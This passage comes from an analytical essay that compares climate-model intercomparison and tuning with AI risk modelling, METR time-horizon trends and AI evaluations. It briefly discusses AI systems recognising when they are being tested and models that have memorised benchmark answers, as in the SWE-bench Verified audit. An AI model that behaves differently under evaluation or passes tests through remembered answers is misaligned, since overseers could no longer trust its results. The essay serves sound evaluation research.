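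The part on hacking came closer to CMIP's design. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that testers from Britain, Australia and the European Union agreed on a baseline for two AI systems and two sets of hacking challenges. The baseline fixed the temperature (how random the output is), the number of attempts and the amount of text an agent could process. Each team then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. One system used up its text allowance on about 81% of the harder challenges it failed, but doubling the allowance produced almost no extra successes. Higher temperatures worsened only one system's results. The choice between the two sets of challenges had the largest effect.

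These results seem to vary less than the pilot's, probably in part because the testers had agreed on the set-up beforehand and allowed generous limits. They also cover only two AI systems, and UK AISI warns of limited statistical power. The agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the success rates may be too low.

Exercises of this kind measure the uncertainty in a test score, which anyone who uses the score in a risk model needs to know. In climate science, the equivalent is checking thermometers and satellite records. Even if every institute obtained the same score for an AI system, two risk models could produce very different estimates of harm from it.

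### Two designs for a risk model

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and compares two leading designs, scenario-based estimation and Bayesian networks.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the scenario-based design in six steps. The analyst first chooses scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. The analyst then breaks each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage of the attack, and the damage from a successful attempt. Next, the analyst estimates these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, which gives a baseline.

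The fourth step is to choose indicators, such as an AI system's score on a set of hacking challenges. Experts then estimate how a given score would change each quantity. They give a best guess and a range, then revise them after seeing one another's answers. Finally, a computer draws random values from these ranges and multiplies them, many times over, to produce a distribution of annual harm.

To illustrate the multiplication with invented numbers, suppose 100 gangs each make five attempts a year, an attempt must get through three stages with chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The chance of getting through all three stages is 10%, so the expected damage is 500 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $100 million a year. Now suppose the experts think that an AI system with a certain score would attract 50 more gangs and raise the three chances to 60%, 50% and 60%. The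 overall chance rises to 18%, and these moderate changes together nearly triple the expected damage, to 750 × 0.18 × $2 million, or $270 million a year.

A companion study applied the method to cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues report that it found AI increased the risk across the types of attack it covered. In some scenarios AI made attackers more capable, and in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part.

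A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. In the version Jackson and colleagues describe, the variables include defences as well as the AI system's abilities, and the main output is the probability that a threat crosses a stated threshold. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

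The smallest useful network has one arrow, from an AI system's hacking ability to the success of an attack. Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that the ability is high, and that attacks succeed 40% of the time if it is high and 10% if it is low. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 19%. If the system then passes a test that high-ability systems pass 80% of the time and low-ability systems 20% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability of high ability to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The chance of a successful attack rises to about 29%. In a larger network, evidence updates the probabilities across many arrows in the same way.

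The arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, so the network can't directly represent attackers and defenders who adapt to each other. The tables also grow quickly. A variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight rows and one with ten needs 1,024, and somebody has to supply a probability for every row.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), offers another design. Its users start with the AI system's properties, including its abilities, knowledge and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because they consider precise probabilities unjustified for events without a track record. Starting with these properties may reveal dangers that an analyst who starts with known kinds of attack would miss, but the bands are too coarse to show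 the effect of a modest safeguard.

### Three objections to these designs

Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at helping its user avoid detection. Modelling the dependence is laborious because any two parameters may be related, and five parameters form ten pairs, while ten form 45.

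Treating the stages of an attack as independent can cause a large error. Suppose an attack has three stages, each with an average chance of success of 50%. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. But suppose the averages come from two equally likely cases, a strong AI system that gets through each stage 90% of the time and a weak one that does so 10% of the time. The attack then succeeds about 73% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second, or 36.5% on average. An analyst who assumed independence could estimate every stage correctly and still understate the risk by a factor of nearly three. A Bayesian network could capture this dependence with a single variable for the system's general ability, if the analyst thinks to include it.

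Choosing scenarios is a separate problem, because nobody can model every route to harm and a total over the chosen scenarios leaves out the rest. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company decide which safeguard to install first, but it is much less useful to a regulator deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release. Coverage is incomplete even for cyberattacks, which experts have catalogued for years, and there are no past cases of AI systems escaping human control from which to start a list.

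There are also almost no outcomes to check the estimates against. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that these risk models describe have not happened. Lesser incidents help only a little, because reports of the damage conflict and common trackers of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing components of the models instead. For example, researchers could give some novice hackers an AI system and compare their results with the experts' estimates of how much it would help. This would improve one number in the model, but it couldn't reveal a route to harm that the model leaves out.

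### What happens when only the numbers vary

The 2022 forum essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* shows why a wide range of parameter values is no substitute for more than one model structure. In it, Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argued that the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. The essay's main statistical point was that "means are misleading" when an estimate multiplies several very uncertain probabilities.

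The point is correct, as a small example shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. The average risk is 0.5 to the fourth power, or 6.25%. But there are 16 equally likely combinations of the four probabilities, and in 11 of them the risk is below 3%. A few high-risk combinations pull up the average. In this model, the average risk is therefore about 6%, even though the risk is probably below 3%.

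These results assume that all four things must go wrong. Critics on the forum objected that a risk model with so many necessary steps gives biased results compared with a broader set of models. In the example, suppose there is a 10% chance that any single failure would be enough. The average risk under that structure is about 94%, and the average across both structures is 0.9 × 6.25% + 0.1 × 93.75%, or 15%. That is more than double the original 6.25%, although none of the four probabilities has changed.

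The essay's author, who posted as Froolow, accepted that it had treated the structure as fixed, but not that other structures would necessarily raise the risk of the specific catastrophe in question. A follow-up essay let catastrophe and a solution to the control problem arrive in either order, which lowered the estimate by about a third. Froolow concluded that people who estimate AI risk should describe the structure of their models much more explicitly. That is good advice whether the correction raises or lowers the estimate, since readers can't challenge an assumption they haven't seen.

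In the comments on Froolow's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a reader also asked what would justify combining possible worlds by the geometric mean of their odds, which gives high-risk worlds less influence than an ordinary average does. Another average would change the headline number even with the same structure and inputs, so an intercomparison would have to hold the averaging method constant too.

### Why the workshop expects several models

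Participants in the 2026 workshop were moving towards agreement that the field will need several risk models. One of the two reasons Jackson and colleagues give is that different decisions call for different designs. A regulator checking whether an AI system has crossed a threshold needs a model that is clear near the threshold, while a company choosing between safeguards needs one that represents how each safeguard works.

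The other reason is structural uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues propose an ensemble of risk models with different assumptions, and cite climate science and the study of infectious disease as precedents. They think agreement between the models justifies more confidence. If the models disagree, analysts can look for the assumption responsible and learn where research would be most valuable. They also point out that two models may give very different figures for annual damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, which may be all that a decision-maker needs.

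The proposal to learn from disagreement is the stronger part. Agreement is less informative because, as Parker argued for climate models, it matters only if the models would probably have disagreed had the conclusion been false. This applies to rankings too. Two risk models may agree that screening users is the best safeguard because both leave out attacks started by an AI system itself, which screening does nothing to stop.

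The climate precedent also helps less with combining the models. Jackson and colleagues mention Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the most skilful, and note that it has produced well-calibrated weather forecasts. Weather forecasters can calculate these weights because they see outcomes every day. There are no outcomes for catastrophic harm from AI, so the weights would have to come from judgement. An early intercomparison would do better to publish each risk model's results separately and explain why they differ than to average them.

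### One set of measurements, several futures

Progress models are easier to compare because everyone can use the same measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that the 50% time horizon doubled every 196.5 days in data going back to 2019, every 130.8 days in data since 2023, and every 88.6 days in data since 2024.

The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and extends each trend.

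| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 43 hours | 160 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 83 hours | 570 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 209 hours | 3,600 hours |

After one year, the slowest trend gives tasks that take a skilled person about a week, and the fastest gives tasks of about five weeks. After two years, the range runs from four working weeks to nearly two working years.

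The choice of starting date is partly a choice of structure. Someone who uses all the data assumes that one growth rate has applied since 2019, while someone who starts in 2024 assumes that the rate changed and that the new one will last. The numerical uncertainty within one of these assumptions is smaller than the difference between them. For the trend since 2023, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives a horizon of 58 to 128 hours after one year. The slowest and fastest trends both give values outside that range.

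These figures are only an illustration. METR fitted the trends before its March correction, which lowered the horizons of recent AI systems more than those of older ones and would probably lengthen the doubling times. The trends also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had a measured human time, and METR estimated the rest.

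More than one explanation fits the recent acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that share can't keep rising as fast. A statistical critique, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the measurements fit several growth curves. If so, a better fit to past data would not settle which row of the table to use, and people would have to argue about causes.

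### How METR's modelling choices move its results

The starting point of 12 hours is also the output of a model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates the estimates under other reasonable assumptions, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, then the highest-scoring AI system.

METR normally assumes that an AI system's success rate falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as tasks get longer. Two numbers define each system's curve: the task length at which the system succeeds half the time and the steepness of the fall. The formula implies that success on very short tasks is almost certain, but AI systems occasionally fail them. Fitting the curve to these failures makes the whole curve flatter, so it stays above 50% up to longer task lengths.

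This means a better record can lead to a lower estimate. When the researcher altered the record so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The estimate for long tasks had partly depended on failures at short ones, because the set had few long tasks to constrain that end of the curve.

When the researcher replaced the logistic curve with other shapes and fitting methods, the highest estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest estimate of its 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI system best predicted groups of tasks left out of the fit, which suggests that estimating a separate steepness for each system adds more noise than information.

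The choice of data mattered at least as much. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could in principle have trained on them. Without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other AI systems changed by 5 to 10%. Nearly all the drop came from a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the researcher thinks the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

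The human times are uncertain too. The researcher estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. Since the longest times in noisy data tend to be overestimates, this noise probably inflates the highest horizons. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, but the researcher puts little weight on the exact size of the reduction.

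Most of these changes lowered the estimate, and nearly all kept it within METR's published confidence interval, which often extends a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. In January, one of the main researchers behind the original time-horizon study had already written in a note for METR (2026) that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

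The study resembles a climate centre swapping parts of its own model. It shows which parts matter, but every version uses the same tasks and measures their difficulty by how long they take humans. METR calls this a very imperfect proxy for difficulty for an AI system. An outside group might reject that measure, and its projections could fall outside the range of METR's alternatives.

### A minimal protocol

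The protocol sketched here illustrates what a first intercomparison could look like. It covers only AI-assisted cyberattacks, because the data on them are better than those on biological weapons or loss of control.

Every group would receive the same dated package of inputs. It would contain test results for one named AI system, including how much they varied between testers, and agreed figures for the number of attackers and attacks without AI. It would also state how well targets are defended, who may use the system and with what safeguards. For future capabilities, it would include three paths for the time horizon, such as those in the table above. Each group would then complete five runs.

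| Run | What the group does | What the results would show |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Assume no AI assistance and constant defences | Disagreement about ordinary cybercrime |
| Past | Use only inputs available at the end of 2024 to project 2025 | Error against recorded incidents |
| Step | Raise one test score sharply and keep all else as in the baseline | Disagreement about how ability turns into harm |
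| Path | Follow each of the three capability paths, with defenders free to adapt | Disagreement about defence and timing |
| Safeguard | Repeat the step run with one specified safeguard | Disagreement about what reduces harm |

The step run has the same purpose as the abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide in CMIP. Suppose one risk model puts annual damage at $100 million in the baseline run and $200 million after the step, while another puts it at $500 million and $1 billion. Both models imply that the AI system doubles the damage, so their disagreement is about how much cybercrime exists without it. Better crime statistics would do more to settle that disagreement than another test of the AI system.

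The past run would be the weakest of the five because incident records are poor and the modellers already know much of what happened in 2025.

All groups would report their results in the same form. The main output could be the probability that annual harm exceeds $1 billion or 50 deaths, the thresholds California's law on advanced AI uses to define catastrophic risk. Each group would also report the full distribution of damage, a ranking of safeguards and the parameters that influence the result most. It would list the scenarios it left out, since readers could otherwise mistake a lower bound for a complete estimate.

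Each group would publish its code and a diagram of its model's structure. Some details could help attackers, so groups may not always be able to publish everything. Workshop participants favoured giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies, and thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its exact parameter values. A coordinating office could keep the sensitive values and run the submitted code itself.

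Groups that build progress models could start sooner, because METR already publishes its analysis code and raw data. They could fit their models to results from AI systems released before a cutoff date, project the time horizons of later systems, and compare the projections with new measurements within months. The comparison would work only while the test tasks are long enough to measure the newest systems.

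### Who could run it, and how many independent models there would be

The network of safety institutes is the obvious candidate to prepare the inputs, because its members have already agreed on common test settings, shared their code and worked out why their results conflicted. It is less clear that they should build the risk models, because workshop participants wanted the people who build a model to be separate from those who check it. Some participants thought developers should produce at least a baseline risk model for their own AI systems, and outside evaluators would then challenge that model with independent information.

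Workshop participants also discussed a body like the IPCC that would synthesise the results of independently developed risk models. They worried that companies and governments would press it towards conservative estimates. The IPCC can compare climate models in its reports because modelling centres already run the same experiments for CMIP. Without an equivalent of CMIP, an AI panel would receive risk models with different inputs and outputs, and could do little more than list them.

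The shortage of independent models is the harder constraint. The scenario-based, Bayesian-network and broad-band methods each have a lead author who also co-wrote the workshop paper. These researchers come from different organisations, but they know one another's methods, which the paper discusses. This is normal in a young field, but it means that three submissions would not provide three independent opinions. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about one and a half independent submissions under the formula given for climate models.

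Models of AI progress have the same problem. For example, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes a researcher's model of AI timelines that is a simplified version of another group's AI Futures Model. If the two give similar dates, that is mostly because one was derived from the other.

AI systems could introduce another dependence between risk models. Few people are expert in both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, so Murray and colleagues have tried using AI systems in their place. If several groups ask the same AI system to estimate their parameters, its mistakes will enter all of their risk models, even if the models have different structures. Jackson and colleagues add that the method becomes circular when the estimates come from the same kind of AI system as the one being assessed.

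Organisers could reduce the dependence between groups by inviting people who did not work on the existing designs, such as insurers, criminologists and engineers who assess nuclear plants. Each group would submit its structure before seeing anyone else's and declare any code, experts or AI systems it shares with other groups. The common inputs would still expose every group to the same data errors, so at least one run should let each group use its own inputs.

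## What does tuning do to a model's claim to predict?

Before a climate model enters an intercomparison, its builders tune it, which means they change uncertain parameters until its output comes close enough to chosen observations of the climate. Every centre has to do some tuning, because an untuned model would drift away from the Earth's actual temperature. But a match with the record is weaker evidence that the model can predict if the builders aimed for that match. AI developers have a similar problem when they train a system to pass one kind of safety test and then cite its results on that kind of test as evidence that it is safe.

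### What modellers adjust

*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) describes three stages of tuning. Modellers first tune a single parameterization, for example by comparing a cloud formula with a detailed simulation of a small area. Next they tune a whole component, such as the atmosphere, while holding the sea surface at its observed temperatures. Finally they join the components and tune the complete model.

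Modellers tune mainly to match the planet's energy balance. About 340 W/m² of sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere, and nearly all of it leaves as reflected light or heat. The oceans take up only about 0.5 W/m². An error of 1 W/m² in a model's balance typically shifts its global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees. Modellers mostly adjust clouds to correct such errors, because a small change is enough and measurements leave room for it. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 W/m² overall, so a 5% change in their effect can create or remove a 1 W/m² error, and the measured effect is uncertain by several W/m².

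Modellers often adjust the speed at which ice crystals fall. If the crystals fall faster, the model has less ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. They look for a speed at which both flows come close to the measured 240 W/m². No instrument can measure the average fall speed across a grid cell, so modellers have considerable freedom in choosing it.

Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in 2014, and 22 said that they adjusted parameters to obtain properties such as energy balance. Energy balance was a decisive target for 70%, and global surface temperature was for 26%. The centres disagreed about whether to tune to the warming observed since the nineteenth century, which 35% rated a very important or decisive target and 30% would not consider at all during development.

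Tuning can't remove every error. Many models wrongly produce two bands of heavy rain in the tropical Pacific, one on each side of the equator, and adjusting parameters rarely fixes this. Such a persistent error suggests a structural fault, as does a parameter that works only at an implausible value or needs different values in different regions. Modellers can therefore learn about structural uncertainty from failed tuning if they record the failures.

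Successful tuning can hide such a fault. Hourdin and colleagues call it overtuning when modelers improve a model's match with a few observations but make it represent processes that nobody checked less accurately. An overtuned model is also harder to improve. If errors in its cloud and rain formulas offset each other, replacing either formula with a better one will make the model look worse.

### Similar present climates, different warming

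Several combinations of parameter values can usually meet the same tuning targets. In *Tuning the climate of a global model*, Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues (2012) built three plausible versions of the Max Planck Institute's climate model and found that the choice among them affected climate sensitivity less than expected.

Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013) got a less reassuring result in *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, using CM3, a model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL). They made two alternative versions by changing uncertain cloud parameters, then simulated 1860 to 2005 with the original and both alternatives. The three versions had almost the same climate for 1981–2000, but they differed by up to 1.2 W/m² in how much pollution cooled the planet by changing clouds. As a result, they warmed by very different amounts over the twentieth century.

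| Version of CM3 | Cooling from pollution's effect on clouds | Twentieth-century warming |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative with stronger cooling | Strongest | About zero |
| Original | Intermediate | 0.22 degrees |
| Alternative with weaker cooling | Weakest | 0.57 degrees |
| Observations | Uncertain | 0.53 to 0.59 degrees |

A centre that checked only the present climate would have had little reason to prefer any of the three versions. Choosing by past warming would have favoured the third, but that version has the least realistic setting for when cloud droplets turn to rain. Hourdin and colleagues explain that its droplets do so at a smaller size than measurements support.

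Researchers can explore such choices with a perturbed-parameter ensemble, a set of versions of one model with different parameter values. Stainforth and colleagues (2005) did this in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases*, using the home computers of thousands of volunteers. Climate sensitivity in their versions ranged from under 2 to over 11 degrees, a far wider range than across all the CMIP6 models. This shows that a centre's single published version leaves out a lot of parametric uncertainty. The result doesn't make 11 degrees likely, because the range depends on which parameters the researchers changed and how far, and further checks may rule out some versions.

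Most centres can't run their largest model thousands of times, so statisticians build emulators, which are fast statistical approximations trained on a limited number of real runs. Hourdin and colleagues describe one for a British climate model that needed only 16 runs of the full model, supplemented by many runs of a coarser version. Emulators also make history matching practical, in which researchers rule out parameter values that clearly conflict with observations and keep the rest, instead of searching for one best setting. The remaining versions of the model give a range of projections.

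### How two errors can cancel

Past warming depends on both the forcing and the model's resistance to it. The resistance is the feedback strength plus the rate at which the deep ocean takes up heat, both in W/m² per degree. While forcing rises gradually,

warming ≈ forcing / resistance

Two models can therefore show the same past warming for different reasons.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
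| Past forcing | 2.0 W/m² | 2.6 W/m² |
| Resistance | 2.0 W/m² per degree | 2.6 W/m² per degree |
| Past warming | 1.0 degree | 1.0 degree |
| Later warming, with a forcing of 3.9 W/m² | 1.95 degrees | 1.5 degrees |

The past total doesn't show which model is right, but model A warms 30% more than model B under the larger forcing. The long-run difference would be even larger. If the ocean takes up 0.8 W/m² per degree in both models, their feedback strengths are 1.2 and 1.8 W/m² per degree, which give climate sensitivities of about 3.3 and 2.2 degrees.

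Past forcing is uncertain mainly because of aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air. They reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, which offsets some of the warming from greenhouse gases. *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) found that total human forcing differed by a factor of two among the models of the time, and that models with higher sensitivity tended to have less forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold. This pattern could explain why models with different sensitivities had all reproduced past warming fairly well. It could also mean that some centres had tuned to the temperature record, perhaps without intending to. However, Hourdin and colleagues note that there are other explanations and that the pattern is less clear in CMIP5.

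The cancellation won't last, because greenhouse gases are likely to dominate future forcing as clean-air rules reduce aerosols. The timing of past warming can also reveal the cancellation. Winton (2020) concluded that CM4.0, a later GFDL model, responds too strongly to greenhouse gases, and that an excessive response to aerosols and land-use change hid this error until recent decades. Matching the course of warming over a century is therefore a stronger test of a model than matching the total.

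### Lowering a sensitivity on purpose

Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, are unusually open about tuning to the temperature record. In 2013, the Max Planck Institute finished correcting programming errors in its atmosphere model. The corrected version had a climate sensitivity of about 7 degrees, twice that of its predecessor, because low tropical clouds disappeared quickly as it warmed. The earlier model had already warmed more than the real planet over the twentieth century, and the team did not want to put the errors back, so they decided to aim for a sensitivity of about 3 degrees.

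The usual way to measure sensitivity, abruptly quadrupling carbon dioxide, would have taken weeks or months per attempt. The team instead ran the atmosphere alone twice, once with observed sea temperatures and once with the sea 4 degrees warmer everywhere. They estimated the feedback strength from the change in energy balance per degree. Using the simple formula F/λ, they inferred that half the old model's feedback strength meant twice its sensitivity. Ten simulated years were enough, and both runs could finish overnight.

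The most effective way to lower the sensitivity without obvious harm to the rest of the model was to increase the rate at which rising air in shallow clouds mixes with the air around it. Later changes raised the sensitivity back to 4.8 degrees, and some of the fixes left Arctic sea ice too thin and tropical land too dry. After further compromises, the final version had a sensitivity of about 2.8 degrees. The average of its 100 simulations of the past closely followed the observed long-term warming.

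Mauritsen and Roeckner also asked whether they could have kept the 7-degree sensitivity and offset it with stronger aerosol cooling. In a simple model with two ocean layers, a sensitivity of 7 degrees gave about half a degree too much warming. More than doubling the aerosol cooling, from 0.65 to about 1.5 W/m², corrected the total but made the simulated planet too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s, because aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then levelled off while greenhouse forcing kept rising. Several CMIP6 models with high sensitivity show the same cold pattern. An error in how the regional pattern of sea warming affects heat loss could still hide a high sensitivity.

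The tuned model may well be better than the version it replaced. But the team tuned it to match past warming, so the match provides little independent evidence that the model is right. Its sensitivity of 2.8 degrees also adds little support to other estimates near 3, because the team chose the sensitivity target from their collective experience as of 2014.

This kind of choice also affects the spread of an ensemble. If feedbacks vary randomly from model to model, a few models should have very high sensitivities, but CMIP3 and CMIP5 contained none. Mauritsen and Roeckner suggest that centres may have discarded such models, as their own institute did, although they can't say how common this was. The narrow ranges in CMIP3 and CMIP5 may therefore partly reflect modellers' shared sense of which sensitivities were reasonable. Hourdin and colleagues warn that if every centre tuned to the same observations,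 the spread would shrink, which would hide the uncertainty without reducing it.

### Can data used in tuning also confirm a model?

Many climate scientists hold that a match with data used to tune a model can't build confidence in it. The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013) argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that it can, at least on the Bayesian account of evidence, in which data support one hypothesis over another if they are more likely under the first.

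Their simplest example is a straight line whose slope and height can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 16 possible lines. A scientist who compares these lines with the data and picks the one that fits best is tuning. The same comparison provides evidence for the chosen line over the other 15, so the scientist can use the same data for both tuning and confirmation.

Steele and Werndl also accept the more controversial claim that the data can support the general structure, such as a straight line rather than a curve. A small calculation shows why. Suppose each of two structures has four equally plausible settings, and each setting gives some probability to the observed record.

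| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure A | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Structure B | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

After tuning, both structures use setting 1 and fit equally well. But the record was twice as likely under structure A, because more of A's settings are compatible with it. The data therefore favour A by two to one, even though the modellers also used them for tuning.

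Another philosopher, Frisch (2014), defends a weaker version of the scientists' view in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*. Frisch argues that, under conditions climate modelling meets, a successful prediction supports a model more than a match its builders tuned it to produce. The prediction can be evidence of good features that are hard to detect directly. For example, a skilled team with many adjustable parameters might get a model with a poor cloud formula to reproduce past warming, but that model would be less likely to predict something the team had not tuned it to match.

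The two positions are closer in practice than they look. The Bayesian calculation requires the average in the last column of the table, but a modelling centre usually publishes only the tuned version of its model. An outsider who sees two models that fit equally well can't tell whether other settings of each model would have fitted too. Steele and Werndl's argument therefore works best when modellers disclose the settings they tried. Steele and Werndl also recognise that the comparison covers only known model structures, so it can't support a model against alternatives that nobody has thought of.

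Holding back some data avoids part of the difficulty. In cross-validation, researchers tune a model on some of the data, predict the rest, and repeat with a different part left out each time. In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), Steele and Werndl accept that this method partly supports the intuition in favour of fresh data. In *Model-selection theory* (2018), they still call a general ban on using data twice too crude.

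The temperature record is hard to hold back as a test because everyone already knows it. Curry (2016), in *Climate modelers open up their black boxes to scrutiny*, quotes modellers who admit that a model unable to reproduce twentieth-century warming would probably never be published. Knowing the record can also influence a model without formal tuning. A team may stop adjusting a parameter once the warming looks right, or leave out a process because the model seems to do well without it. Mauritsen and Roeckner say their institute long saw little reason to include the effect of aerosols on clouds, since past warming already looked reasonable. Ancient climates are less likely to have influenced a model, but they provide a less precise test.

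### Training against a safety test

AI developers train their systems to refuse dangerous requests by giving them examples and rewarding the right responses, then test them on other dangerous requests. Even if no test request appeared in training, the test requests may resemble the training requests in topic, wording and length. A high score then shows that the system has learned to handle requests of that kind. It is weaker evidence of how the system would respond to a user who spreads a dangerous project over several weeks.

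The comparison with tuning is limited because tuning a climate model does not change the climate, whereas training changes the AI system itself and may make it safer. It remains uncertain whether any improvement extends beyond the kind of situation tested.

Training a system on tests similar to the one used to evaluate it can make a pass weaker evidence of safety. To use invented numbers, suppose an evaluator thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe in general use. A safe system would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one 20% of the time. A pass raises the probability of safety to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%. If the developer has trained the system on similar tests, so that even a system that is unsafe elsewhere would pass 85% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or 53%. The training may also have made the system more likely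 to be safe, but the test can no longer show whether it did. Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, could weaken the evidence in the same way.

A developer can also overfit a test without training on it. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a system that each fail 5% of the time. It gives each version the same 200 test questions and releases the one with the best score. The average version will fail ten questions, but by chance the best of the 20 will typically fail only about five. The company would then report about half the true failure rate, even though nobody cheated. Testing the chosen version once on a new set of questions would correct the error.

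### The SWE-bench audit

A well-documented failure of this kind involves SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming rather than safety. It contains 500 problems taken from real repairs to public software, and developers have widely used it to report progress. An AI system receives the description of a fault and must change the code so that it passes hidden checks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) announced that OpenAI would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

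OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 system did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the checks accepted only repairs written in a particular way, such as with a function name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the checks required features that the description left out. These percentages don't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI had chosen the problems for their difficulty. But the 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the full 500, so an AI system that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure improvement.

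The audit also found that AI systems had seen some of the answers. OpenAI used another AI system to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the problems, over up to 15 exchanges. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its written reasoning on one of them, it referred to a software release that contained the missing detail.

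Faulty checks lower the score by rejecting good repairs, and remembered answers raise it, much as strong aerosol cooling and high sensitivity have opposite effects on the warming a climate model simulates. A score near 80% could therefore look plausible even if both errors were large. A newer system might gain points by remembering more answers, and a forecaster who extended the trend would mistake the gain for growing ability. OpenAI did not estimate how many points each fault added or removed.

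OpenAI competes on the test it is judging, so an outside opinion is useful. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, also labels the test "Flawed" after a review, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended replacing the test with SWE-bench Pro, in which its search found fewer and milder signs of remembered answers.

The two faults affect risk assessment in opposite ways. OpenAI says that tracking and forecasting programming ability is an important part of its framework for severe risks. On a test of this ability, remembered answers could make a system look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is, while faulty checks could delay the discovery of a dangerous ability. The effects are reversed on a test of safe behaviour, where remembered answers would make an unsafe system look safe.

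### Risk models fitted to the trend they extend

Analysts can make a similar mistake with a risk model if they choose its growth rate to match past test results and then assume the match shows that the rate will continue. As in Kiehl's case, several combinations of causes may explain the same past growth.

Suppose the time horizon has doubled twice a year, close to METR's long-run trend. One analyst's model attributes three-quarters of this growth to increases in computing power and the rest to better methods. Another analyst's model attributes a quarter to computing power and the rest to methods. Both models fit the past perfectly, and if nothing changes, both project that a 12-hour horizon will reach 192 hours in two years. But if computing power starts to grow half as fast, the first model projects 1.25 doublings a year and a horizon of about 68 hours, while the second projects 1.75 doublings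 a year and about 136 hours.

Holding back the most recent results would help distinguish the two models only if the mix of causes had already changed during the period those results cover. Otherwise both models would predict them equally well. A more informative test would be to find a developer whose computing power had grown unusually slowly and see whether its systems had fallen behind. Climate modellers similarly learn more from decades when aerosols and greenhouse gases followed different paths than from the total warming over a century.

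### What developers would have to disclose

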